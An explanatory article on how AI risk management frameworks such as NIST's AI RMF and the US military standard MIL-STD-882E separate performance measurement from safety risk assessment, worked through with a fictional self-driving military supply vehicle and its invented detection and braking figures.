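# How AI risk management frameworks separate measurement from safety risk assessment

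## What is the difference between measuring an AI system and assessing its safety risk?

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could cause harm, making that harm less likely or less severe, and deciding whether to use the system at all. Governments, standards bodies, armed forces and AI companies have published frameworks that set out what an organisation should check and who should check it. These frameworks usually include measurement, which means gathering evidence, in numbers or by structured judgement, of how well a system performs or how far it lives up to a value such as fairness. They usually also include safety risk management, which means finding the conditions that could lead to harm, estimating how severe and how likely the harm is, reducing it, and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The two tasks share a lot of evidence, and people often mistake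 a good result on the first for a good result on the second.

### One vehicle, two claims

In this fictional example, an army uses an uncrewed vehicle to carry supplies between a depot and a forward camp. The vehicle weighs two tonnes when loaded and drives itself along five kilometres of dirt track, where soldiers and local farmers also walk. A camera on the front sends images to a detector, which is software that has learned from labelled images what a person looks like. When the detector reports a person ahead, the vehicle brakes. A soldier at the depot watches the video and can stop the vehicle by radio. All figures about the vehicle are also fictional.

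The manufacturer reports that the detector finds 98% of people. To support this claim, it needs to run the detector on images in which someone has marked every person, and count how many the detector finds. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises pairing any accuracy figure with a test set that represents the conditions of expected use, and with details of the test method. It also suggests looking at false alarms as well as misses. A careful manufacturer would therefore report how often the detector identifies a person who isn't there, and whether the 98% holds at dusk or for someone sitting down, which are still facts about the detector.

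Now suppose the commander wants to know whether the risk of killing someone is acceptable. Most of the information needed to answer this isn't in the test images. To estimate deaths from a miss rate, the commander also needs to know how many people use the track, how fast the vehicle drives, how much road it needs to stop, whether the detector picks up a missed person half a second later, and whether the soldier at the depot is paying attention. The vehicle could also cause harm without missing anyone. For example, it could detect a farmer correctly, brake hard on a slope and shed its load onto a soldier walking beside it. Finally, somebody has to decide how much danger to farmers and soldiers the army will accept to get water and ammunition to the camp, which can't be determined by testing more images.

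The same detector, with the same score, could be acceptable on a fenced test range and intolerable in a village market. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, makes a similar point in a column for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. She writes that a gun fired in an empty desert, pointed away from the shooter, is both reliable and safe, while the same gun fired in a crowded mall is just as reliable but no longer safe. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), another chapter of the same framework, warns that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low, so the commander cannot judge the risk from the lack of a good score either.

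### The basic terms

The vocabulary below covers both tasks. Frameworks vary in their wording, and some use one of these words for another's meaning.

| Term | Meaning | For the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad commitment that people judge a system against | A human stays responsible for what the vehicle does |
| Trustworthiness characteristic | A quality that a framework asks assessors to examine; some documents call it a property | Robustness: the detector still works in rain and dust |
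| Metric | A defined quantity for use in measurement | The share of people in the test images that the detector finds |
| Harm | Death, injury or other damage | A farmer's broken leg |
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | The vehicle is moving towards a person and is not braking |
| Risk | The combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is | A death, at some estimated rate per year of driving |
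| Residual risk | The risk left once mitigations are in place and working | What remains after a speed limit and a second sensor |
| Risk tolerance | The level of risk an organisation is prepared to accept | The army's upper limit on that rate |
| Risk owner | The person with authority to accept a residual risk and answer for it | A named official or commander |
| Operational design domain | The conditions that the designers built the system for | This track, in daylight, below 15 km/h |
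| Assurance case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true; in a safety case, the claim is that the system is acceptably safe | A written argument that cites test scores, stopping distances and training records |

Definitions of risk are fairly similar. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines risk as a combination of the severity of a "mishap" (a damaging event) and its probability. NIST's definition combines the same two factors but allows for good consequences as well as bad.

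The definitions differ in what counts as harm. The military standard defines a hazard in terms of death, injury, occupational illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by authors in the US defence department and two research organisations, borrows that definition but replaces the list with the word "harm". Its meaning of harm includes undesirable effects on society and on the mission. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants therefore creates a hazard under the framework's definition, but probably not under the military standard's.

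NIST uses "residual risk" for whatever risk remains after treatment, but the US military dropped its own version, "residual mishap risk", from the 2012 standard. Rodriguez (2012) explained in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the standard's vocabulary, that the old concept required officials to accept a risk only once, after engineers had finished their mitigations, and encouraged programmes to "close" a hazard and stop looking for improvements. But since March 2007, defence policy had required officials to accept the risk before people, equipment or the environment were exposed to a known hazard. For the supply vehicle, somebody must therefore accept the risk of the first field trial, long before the final design exists.

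Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who is deciding. NIST describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and declines to prescribe a level. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate "acceptance authority" is willing to accept without further mitigation. This authority is roughly the risk owner, and more serious risks require a more senior one. Under this definition, an official's decision determines whether a risk is acceptable, so engineers could not find out by examining the vehicle more closely.

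Both the measurement and the safety argument apply only within the operational design domain. Kapusta and colleagues include this limit in the main claim of their assurance case, which is that within a "defined scope" the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. If the army sends the vehicle down another track at night, neither the 98% figure nor the safety argument applies.

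### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

Much of the confusion between measuring an AI system and assessing its safety risk comes from the word "reliability". In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood is unsafe, even though it is reliable because it meets its requirement to make chemicals.

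Conversely, an unreliable component can be part of a safe system. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of AI weather prediction in aviation. A wrong forecast can cost money, but it need not endanger anyone, because real-time measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Dobbe argues from this that nobody can establish the safety of an AI model by examining the model alone. A whole system can also be both unreliable and safe. A supply vehicle that halts at every bush would seldom deliver anything but would hardly ever run anyone over, though its failure to deliver might endanger troops waiting for ammunition.

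NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its landing legs and software both met their specifications. As the legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the descent engines too early. Testing either component against its own requirements would presumably have found no fault, and making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

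*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), which includes a case study of an uncrewed ground vehicle, separates the two ideas less sharply. It treats reliability claims as claims about the probability of failures and safety claims as claims about the failures relevant to safety, so the same statistical reasoning applies to both. This makes sense for the supply vehicle's missed detections, which testers can count as failures, but it doesn't help assess the risk of the load sliding off during a correct emergency stop.

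Leveson distrusts numerical risk estimates as well as reliability figures. In her Communications of the ACM column, she draws on hundreds of accident reports and says that virtually every one involved a system whose probabilistic risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not occur. But we can't tell from accident reports how many systems with similar assessments never had an accident. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that such an assessment covers only the causes its analysts thought to include.

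### Two traditions

The practice of starting from hazards comes from American missile programmes. When the Air Force was developing its Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s, each engineer looked after his own component, and nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, relays an Air Force account of how one silo was destroyed. Its designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, but had not considered that a crew would have to lower the missile, still fuelled, if they didn't fire it. The first time a crew tried this, the drive mechanism failed in the last five feet and the silo was destroyed.

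The Air Force published its first system safety specification in 1962. A 1966 directive extended the requirement to all defence development contracts, and the first edition of the MIL-STD-882 standard followed in June 1969. An amended version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety*, came out in September 2023.

System safety analysis begins early, often before there is anything to test. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson (2013) estimates that 70 to 90% of the design decisions that affect safety are made during the concept, requirements and architecture stages. Few numbers are available at that point, so analysts rely largely on judgement. An analyst would start with the supply vehicle heading towards a person and work backwards through the brakes, the radio link, the operator's workload and the pressure to deliver on time. They would consider the detector's score late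 in the analysis, as one item among many.

AI ethics principles are much younger, and they begin with the qualities that people want a system to have. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed guidelines that companies, research institutions and public bodies had issued over the previous five years. They found that the guidelines converged on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm), responsibility and privacy. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), the survey covered 84 documents; transparency appeared in 87% of them and non-maleficence in 71%. The documents agreed less than those counts suggest, because they differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to carry them out. Governments also adopted principles, and those of the Organisation for Economic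 Co-operation and Development (OECD), adopted in 2019, were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, on the 2024 update, reports that 47 jurisdictions support them.

An assessor from this second school would take a principle such as responsibility or robustness, break it into characteristics, and look for a metric or a structured judgement for each. This approach finds problems that the missile engineers' method was not designed to find. For example, the supply vehicle's camera films farmers all day, which may be wrong even though it injures nobody. But an assessor working from a list of desirable qualities has no particular reason to think about counterweights.

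### Where frameworks put safety

Frameworks that draw on these traditions have settled into three arrangements.

Some guidance treats safety as one characteristic among several and assesses it in the same way as the rest. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for teams that build AI systems, tends toward this approach. It covers safety through accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, and describes a reliable system as one that behaves exactly as its designers intended. A team can test for most of these properties, but software can follow its specification and still cause an accident, as the Mars Polar Lander's software probably did.

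Other frameworks make safety a separate process with its own steps and records. The process in the Department of Defense standard has eight elements, from documenting the approach and identifying hazards to accepting the risk and managing it for the rest of the system's life. The standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, but the process has the more attainable goal of acceptable risk within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. A separate process can also leave gaps. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that confirms the reliability of a robot's mechanical parts but never learns that a doctored image could send the robot into an unsafe manoeuvre, because adversarial inputs were outside its remit.

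In the third arrangement, safety is both a listed characteristic and a subject of risk management, which causes much of the confusion. NIST includes "safe" in its list of trustworthiness characteristics and, under the same heading, calls for safety risk management that draws on transport and healthcare. The OECD makes safety part of a principle in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, and also asks organisations to assess and manage potential risks continually. The two roles are compatible, since a quality can need a process to secure it, but they become confused when somebody fills in a form. Suppose the supply vehicle's assessors work down a list of characteristics and write "met" beside safety because the detector reached its 98% target. The commander reads that as a decision about risk and sends the vehicle out, although nobody has estimated how often it will hit someone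 or agreed to take responsibility when it does.

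## How does a measured error rate become a safety risk?

MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard, sets out a procedure for turning a figure like the detector's 2% miss rate into a decision about risk. A programme first documents its approach, identifies hazards and assesses their risks. It then looks for mitigations, applies them and verifies that they work. Finally, it has the right official accept the remaining risk, and it keeps managing that risk until it scraps the system. Engineers may repeat steps as the design changes.

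The September 2023 amendment is still the latest version; GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists it as active. In a Pentagon conference talk, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) explain that the amendment added a definition of civilian harm and a request that programmes include requirements for limiting it in their specifications. A farmer's death was already the worst kind of mishap under the 2012 text. The new definition also covers, as far as practicable, damage to the services civilians depend on.

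A joint working group chartered in 2021 has been considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace it with one from outside government. According to slides from a National Defense Industrial Association (2023) conference, the group had found 31 outside candidates and would accept one only if it met all ten of the group's essential criteria, including a requirement for formal risk acceptance. In a second talk in 2024, DeLuca and Vega counted 62 gaps in the existing text and described a possible 882F. But the Department of the Air Force (2026) still used the 2023 amendment in a local safety supplement issued on 1 May for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre. The categories and bands below come from the 2012 text.

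### Rating the hazard

Analysts start by listing hazards. The Department of Defense requires them to consider the system's hardware, software, users and operating environment, and to draw on accident records and experience with similar systems. They enter each hazard in a tracking system, along with the estimated risk, the chosen mitigations, the evidence that those mitigations work and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. The vehicle moving towards a person without braking and the load sliding off during an emergency stop would be separate entries.

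They then rate how bad the mishap could be. A mishap belongs in a category if it meets any one of the criteria in that category's row.

| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
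| Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one day's work | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness costing no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A loaded two-tonne vehicle can kill a pedestrian, so the unbraked encounter is Catastrophic, however rarely it happens.

The probability level reflects how rare a mishap is. The mandatory part of the standard describes the levels mostly in words (a Probable mishap "will occur several times in the life of an item"), but the department generally prefers numbers where representative data exist, and an appendix gives example numerical bands. A programme may use different bands if it gets approval. This table shows the example bands beside the risk matrix, which gives a risk level for each combination of probability and severity.

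| Probability level | Example band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | 0.1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable | 0.01 to under 0.1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional | 0.001 to under 0.01 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote | 0.000001 to under 0.001 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable | Under 0.000001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
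| F, Eliminated | Cannot happen | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The Probable and Occasional bands each cover a factor of ten, while the Remote band covers a factor of a thousand. A potentially fatal hazard is always rated at least Medium unless the designers remove it altogether. Training, warnings and protective equipment are not enough for a rating of Eliminated.

### The supply vehicle's first rating

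The numbers in this example are invented. One vehicle will meet people on the track 200 times over its working life, and its detector misses the person in 2% of these encounters. The manufacturer has also fitted a backup brake, which uses its own laser sensor to stop the vehicle when something is close in front. The backup brake fails 1% of the time. For simplicity, nobody else intervenes, and every encounter in which neither system brakes kills one person. This is too pessimistic, because some people would jump out of the way.

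Expected deaths = encounters × miss rate × backup failure rate = 200 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.04

The detector misses four people over the vehicle's life, and the backup brake fails in one of every hundred misses, so a hundred of these vehicles would kill about four people, or 0.04 per vehicle. An expected number of deaths this small is almost the same as the probability of at least one death, so the analysts can look up 0.04 directly. It falls in the Probable band, and a Catastrophic mishap that is Probable carries a High risk.

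The calculation depends on the measure of exposure. The 0.04 is counted over the life of one vehicle, but the standard also allows miles driven, years of service and other measures. Per encounter, the same vehicle has a probability of death of 0.0002, which is Remote and would make the risk only Serious, even though nothing about the track has changed. The Arnold supplement warns that a hazard's probability "is without meaning" without a specific exposure period, and the defence-wide standard requires programmes to document their numerical definitions. Neither specifies which measure the army must choose, so a programme that wanted a better rating could look for a measure that produced one. The appendix notes that the size of the fleet matters too, because a small risk from one vehicle adds up over fifty.

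### A better detector or fewer people

A better detector may not lower a High rating. If the manufacturer halves the miss rate to 1%, expected deaths fall to 0.02, which is still Probable and still High. The improvement would save two lives across a hundred vehicles, but the bands are too wide for it to change the rating. To bring the risk down to Serious by improving the detector alone, the manufacturer would have to get the miss rate below 0.05%, or fewer than one person missed in 2,000.

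Now suppose the army builds a separate, fenced footpath, so the vehicle encounters people only four times in its life. With the original detector, expected deaths are 4 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0008. That falls in the Remote category, so the risk level drops to Serious.

This comparison is a little uneven, because the army cut encounters by a factor of fifty while the manufacturer cut misses by a factor of two. The formula treats the two factors identically, so halving the encounters would also have left the risk High. The factors differ in how much people can reduce them in practice. A fence may well be cheaper than a fiftyfold improvement in computer vision, and an engineer who looked only at the detector would never have considered building a fence.

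The Department of Defense asks programmes to choose mitigations in a fixed order of preference:

1. Remove the hazard by choosing a different design. The army could supply the camp through a pipeline, for instance.
2. Change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, perhaps with a lighter vehicle that cannot exceed walking pace.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the mishap, such as the backup brake.
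4. Add warning devices, such as a horn and a flashing light.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The Arnold supplement ranks physical guards and barriers below design changes and above warnings, so the fence would rank fairly high. An order telling farmers to keep off the track would rank last, and the department says programmes should avoid relying on such measures alone for Catastrophic and Critical mishaps. A fence and an order could both reduce encounters to four and give the same calculated figure of 0.0008, but the order ranks lower because farmers may return to the track when the footpath floods.

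How much mitigation each level of risk requires is less clear. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on applying a second safety standard to military systems, criticises the military standard for doing little to define specific mitigation strategies for each risk rating. The standard gives a ranking and a goal, which is the lowest acceptable risk within cost, schedule and performance, and leaves the programme to decide how to reach that goal.

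### How many trials produced the 2%?

After choosing its mitigations, the programme must verify that engineers have put them in place and validate that they work, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. For the fence, this could mean counting pedestrians on the track for a few months. The detector's 2% figure needs the same scrutiny, because so far it has been treated as exact.

Suppose the manufacturer ran 200 trials and the detector missed four people, a miss rate of 2%. Another 200 trials could easily have produced two misses or seven. If the true miss rate were 5%, the testers would expect ten misses, but they would still see four or fewer about 2.6% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for this result is roughly 0.6% to 5%, so the test can't comfortably rule out a true miss rate two and a half times the measured one.

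At 5%, expected deaths on the fenced track become 4 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.002, which is Occasional, and the risk is High again. The fence and the detector haven't changed, and the rating is higher only because the army stopped assuming that its sample was typical.

The best single estimate is still 0.0008, but the matrix takes one number rather than a range, so the analysts have to choose which figure to look up. The Arnold supplement tells analysts to avoid assumptions where they can, and otherwise to make conservative ones and justify them, which would favour the higher figure. More testing would narrow the range. With four encounters, the miss rate has to be below 2.5% to keep the risk at Serious. If the detector went on missing exactly 2%, the testers would need close to 4,000 trials to bring the upper end of the interval below 2.5%. The unfenced track would require a miss rate under 0.05%,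 and showing that would take more than 7,000 consecutive trials without a miss.

Those numbers hold only if each trial is independent. Two hundred frames of one farmer walking past the camera contain far less information than images of 200 different people in different weather, though both would appear in a report as 200 images. The test conditions must also resemble those on the track. A larger sample from the wrong conditions narrows the interval but does not bring it closer to the true error rate. Kapusta and colleagues point out that testing AI can require more data than is feasible to collect, so testers may be unable to cover all the foreseeable conditions and uncommon scenarios.

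The backup brake has the same problem. If its 1% failure rate came from one failure in 100 trials, the upper end of its interval is also a little over 5%. Using the upper ends for both the detector and the brake would exaggerate the risk, since it's unlikely that both tests understated the failure rate by that much. Using the measured rates for both would assume that neither test understated it.

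### Smoke

The calculation depends on another assumption, which matters more than the sample size. Multiplying 2% by 1% is correct only if the brake fails in 1% of the cases where the detector has already missed someone, but the manufacturer probably measured the brake by itself, on a clear day.

Smoke can hide a person from the camera and also scatter the brake's laser. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event disables two protections meant to back each other up. Suppose smoke makes the backup brake fail in half of the detector's misses. Expected deaths on the fenced track are then 4 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.04, which is Probable and High. This is the same risk level the army had before it built the fence. With the same smoke but no fence, the figure would have been two deaths per vehicle.

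| Case | Encounters | Miss rate | Backup brake fails | Expected deaths | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicle | 200 | 2% | 1% | 0.04 | Probable | High |
| Better detector | 200 | 1% | 1% | 0.02 | Probable | High |
| Fenced track | 4 | 2% | 1% | 0.0008 | Remote | Serious |
| Fenced track, pessimistic miss rate | 4 | 5% | 1% | 0.002 | Occasional | High |
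| Fenced track, smoke | 4 | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | Probable | High |

Half is an extreme case, and a much smaller share would change the rating. The fenced track stays at Serious only if the brake fails in no more than about 1.25% of misses. It already fails in 1% of them for ordinary reasons, so it would reach that limit if only about one miss in 400 happened in thick smoke. Testers would be unlikely to discover this by counting, because at a 2% miss rate they would need about 20,000 trials to collect 400 misses, and some of those trials would have to include smoke.

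Engineers therefore look for common causes by asking what the two systems share. Here these might include smoke, dust, mud on the front panel, a flat battery and a mechanic who reconnects both sensors wrongly. Engineers can then look for remedies to each cause. For example, they could add a radar sensor, which would work through most smoke, or make the vehicle stop when visibility drops, and neither change would affect the detector's score.

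The soldier at the depot is a less independent safeguard than he appears, because he watches video from the same camera. Even in clear air, the Arnold supplement limits how much analysts can rely on a human safeguard. It puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1, and does not let analysts claim a probability level lower than Occasional when a main mitigation depends on a person. The defence-wide matrix rates a Catastrophic mishap at that level as High, so a vehicle that relied mainly on its operator to avoid killing people could never get the lower rating of Serious, however good the operator was.

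### Who accepts what is left

A programme can field a system at any risk level in the matrix, even High, if the right official accepts the risk. The level determines which official that is. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, the senior acquisition official of the military service (or of the whole department) accepts High risks. An official at the level of programme executive officer, who typically oversees a group of programmes, accepts Serious risks. The programme manager accepts Medium and Low risks. Before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, a representative of the users must formally agree.

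The difference between 0.0008 and 0.002 therefore determines which official decides whether to accept the supply vehicle's risk. This gives the programme a reason unrelated to the statistics to prefer the 2% estimate to the 5% one. It also means that our commander can't accept the risk alone. The commander's side of the army would take part through the user representative, who must be of equivalent rank to the accepting official. The farmers, who bear much of the risk, have no such representative in the 2012 procedure.

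Local versions of the defence-wide matrix change its labels. At Arnold, the commander of the complex accepts High risks. Arnold relabels the defence-wide matrix's Serious risks as "Medium" and sends them to a group or division commander. It labels both Medium and Low risks "Low" and sends them to a squadron commander. An official who reads that a system has a Medium risk therefore needs to know which matrix was used.

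### Why software gets different treatment

The calculation above used the detector's miss rate much as an engineer would use a valve's failure rate. For software, the Department of Defense requires programmes to do more than this.

A manufacturer that has sold thousands of valves knows how often they stick. Software doesn't wear out, and a conventional program given the same input in the same state will generally do the same thing each time, so its failures come from design mistakes that particular inputs expose. The department says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be taken from historical data, because programmers usually write software for one application. It concludes that a risk assessment for software cannot rely solely on severity and probability.

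Programmes instead combine severity with how much control the software has over the hardware. The result is a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum analysis and testing the programme must do. The department calls this the level of rigour. These are the results for software that could contribute to a death:

| Software control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum work |
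|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned safe way for anything else to step in and prevent a mishap | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or prompts an operator to act immediately | 1 | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent protections for each hazard | 2 | As above, without the code analysis |
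| Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | Controls nothing relevant to safety and carries no safety information | 5 | None |

The supply vehicle's detector is semi-autonomous if the backup brake is independent of it, and autonomous if smoke disables both. It gets an index of 1 in either case. An index of 1 means that the programme has a lot of work to do before anyone can judge the design. It is not a risk level, and it doesn't mean that the design is unacceptable.

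If a programme does not complete the tasks for index 1, it records the software's contribution as a High risk, and the manager must either fund the missing work or prepare a formal assessment for the official who accepts High risks. For index 2 the default is Serious, and the default drops with each later index. NIST correctly warns that an unmeasured risk might be high or low, but the programme still has to record a risk level, and the defence rule counts missing evidence against the system.

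Once the work is done, an optional appendix suggests rating a software defect by how many independent protections remain after it occurs. For a defect that could lead to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, the risk is High if no protections remain, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain. A bug that disabled the vehicle's detector would leave two protections, the backup brake and perhaps the soldier, so it would rate Medium. In smoke, neither may work, and the same bug would then rate High. Counting protections avoids inventing a probability for the bug, but it depends just as heavily on the protections being independent.

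### What changes with machine learning

Machine learning fits this scheme badly in one respect and rather better in another.

Code analysis is meant to show what software will do. In a learned detector, the code mostly describes how to multiply and add, and the behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training. An analyst could check every line and still not know why the detector misses people who crouch under a bundle of straw. Nobody can write a complete definition of what a person looks like to a camera, so labelled images have to stand in for that requirement. Kapusta and colleagues write that neural networks often behave like black boxes, in which small changes to an input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and that safety processes developed around deterministic systems can prove insufficient. A team could finish every index 1 task on the code and gain much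 less confidence than the same tasks would give it in a conventional braking controller. Scrutinising the training data and test conditions is probably the closest substitute, but the 2012 task list does not explicitly include it.

A detector does produce failure frequencies. Testers can show it thousands of people and count the misses, which is rarely as useful with conventional software. The department's objection to software probabilities is therefore weaker here than for, say, a fault in the program that schedules the vehicle's route. The objection still partly applies, because the frequency depends on the particular set of test images as much as on the detector. The rule allows programmes to use the frequency, since it only bars them from relying *solely* on severity and probability. For the supply vehicle, a sensible reading is to use the miss rate, with its interval, as one piece of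 evidence and to do the level-of-rigour work as well.

For its own systems, the Arnold supplement treats software risks as High when the defence-wide standard would call them Serious. It also suggests that analysts consider Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for software and control systems. Analysts use this method, which grew out of Leveson's work, to find unsafe control actions, such as braking too late or releasing the brake too early, so they can start without a failure rate.

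### Updates and drift

A risk acceptance covers the system as the official reviewed it. The department requires programmes to keep the configuration and documents behind each decision for the life of the system. Programmes must also watch for changes in software, users, missions and accident data, and seek acceptance again if they find a new hazard or a higher risk. At Arnold, any modification requires a new assessment and acceptance. Even without modifications, High risks come up for review every year, the next level down every two years and the lowest level every three.

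Retraining the detector is a modification. The new version could score 1% overall and still be worse at recognising people who are sitting down, because training adjusts many of the detector's numbers at once. The earlier result of four misses in 200 came from a detector the army no longer uses. If the manufacturer sends out a new version every month, the army needs to repeat enough of the testing each month to support the risk it has accepted, or hold updates back until it can. A detector that kept learning while in use would be even harder to manage, because there would be no separate releases to test. Kapusta and colleagues count such learning as a kind of internal drift.

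Drift can also happen without a software change, such as when the lens gets scratched, the weather changes, or the harvest begins and people start carrying loads that hide their outlines. Kapusta and colleagues argue that assurance has to depend on continued checking, with revalidation either at intervals or in response to events. Some events are hard to notice because, unlike a software update, they don't come with a new version number. A scratched lens may leave no record until the system fails to detect a person.

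Drift can also occur outside the detector. The risk on the fenced track was rated Serious based on four encounters over the vehicle's life. If a gap in the fence led to a fifth, expected deaths would reach 0.001, the bottom of the Occasional band, and the risk would be High.

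## How does the NIST framework divide measurement from decisions about risk?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework uses a single process for every kind of AI risk, including physical injuries and leaked medical records. The US military standard, by contrast, has a separate process for safety, which ends when a named official accepts the remaining risk. NIST released version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023 for voluntary use, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The US defence department and others have since built on the framework, and NIST has matched its contents against ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard for AI.

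*AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of NIST's framework, divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under Map, it works out where and how people will use a system and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them. The four functions contain 72 desired outcomes, called subcategories, and a companion Playbook suggests actions for each one. NIST expects most users to set up Govern, then start with Map, and revisit each function as they learn more. It does not intend the outcomes as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

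### One risk, four functions

Suppose that farmers beside the fictional supply vehicle's fenced track burn stubble after the harvest, and smoke sometimes drifts across the track. Suppose also that the army will tolerate at most 0.001 expected deaths over each vehicle's working life.

| Function | What the army does about the smoke | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Decides how all its projects will score risks and who will answer for them | A common scale and a list of responsibilities |
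| Map | Describes the track and its users, hears about the burning from farmers, makes a first estimate of how likely and how bad a collision would be, and records the limit of 0.001 | An initial decision to go ahead, and a list of risks to test |
| Measure | Tests the detector and backup brake together in smoke, and finds that the brake fails in half of the detector's misses | An estimate of 0.04 deaths per vehicle, which is forty times the limit |
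| Manage | Makes the vehicle stop whenever visibility drops, and decides when to withdraw it from service | A changed vehicle, which goes back to Measure for more tests |

NIST spreads most of what the military standard treats as one safety process over all four functions. The army identifies the hazard and makes its first estimate of the risk under Map, before anyone has run a test. If the team had never spoken to the farmers, it would have had no reason to test in smoke, and the results from Measure would have looked fine.

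### What Measure covers

The Measure function starts with choosing metrics. NIST advises organisations to begin with the most significant risks identified in Map, and to document any risk or characteristic that they will not or cannot measure. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on this function, suggests recording metrics that the team considered but did not use. Without that record, a team could try three metrics and report only the most flattering one without anyone outside the team knowing. NIST also wants regular assessments to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

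The largest part of the function, Measure 2, has 13 subcategories. Seven of them match NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

| Characteristic | Subcategory | What the organisation should do | A question for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 2.5 | Demonstrate it, and document how far the results generalise | Does the detector work as well on this track as it did on the test images? |
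| Safe | 2.6 | Demonstrate it, with residual risk within tolerance | Are expected deaths below the army's limit? |
| Secure and resilient | 2.7 | Evaluate and document it | Could somebody jam the radio link? |
| Accountable and transparent | 2.8 | Examine and document the risks | After a collision, could investigators tell which software version was running? |
| Explainable and interpretable | 2.9 | Explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its output in context | Can the soldier at the depot tell why the vehicle stopped? |
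| Privacy-enhanced | 2.10 | Examine and document the risk | Who can watch the footage of farmers, and for how long? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | 2.11 | Evaluate it and document the results | Does the detector miss children more often than adults? |

Under the NIST framework, an organisation should demonstrate that its system is valid, reliable and safe, but for privacy it only needs to examine and document the risk. A team could therefore complete Measure 2.10 by documenting a serious privacy problem, and leave the response to whoever handles the Manage function.

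The characteristics can also conflict. If the army keeps the vehicle's footage for a year, investigators can more easily reconstruct a collision, but the farmers lose more privacy. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off and its size, but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and their exact thresholds to human judgement. Measure therefore includes some decisions about values, even though its main output is evidence.

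The other six subcategories of Measure 2 cover test records, protection of test participants, testing in conditions similar to real use, monitoring in production, environmental impact, and whether the metrics work. Under Measure 3, the organisation tracks risks over time and gives users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. Under Measure 4, it gathers feedback from users and experts in the field on the measurements.

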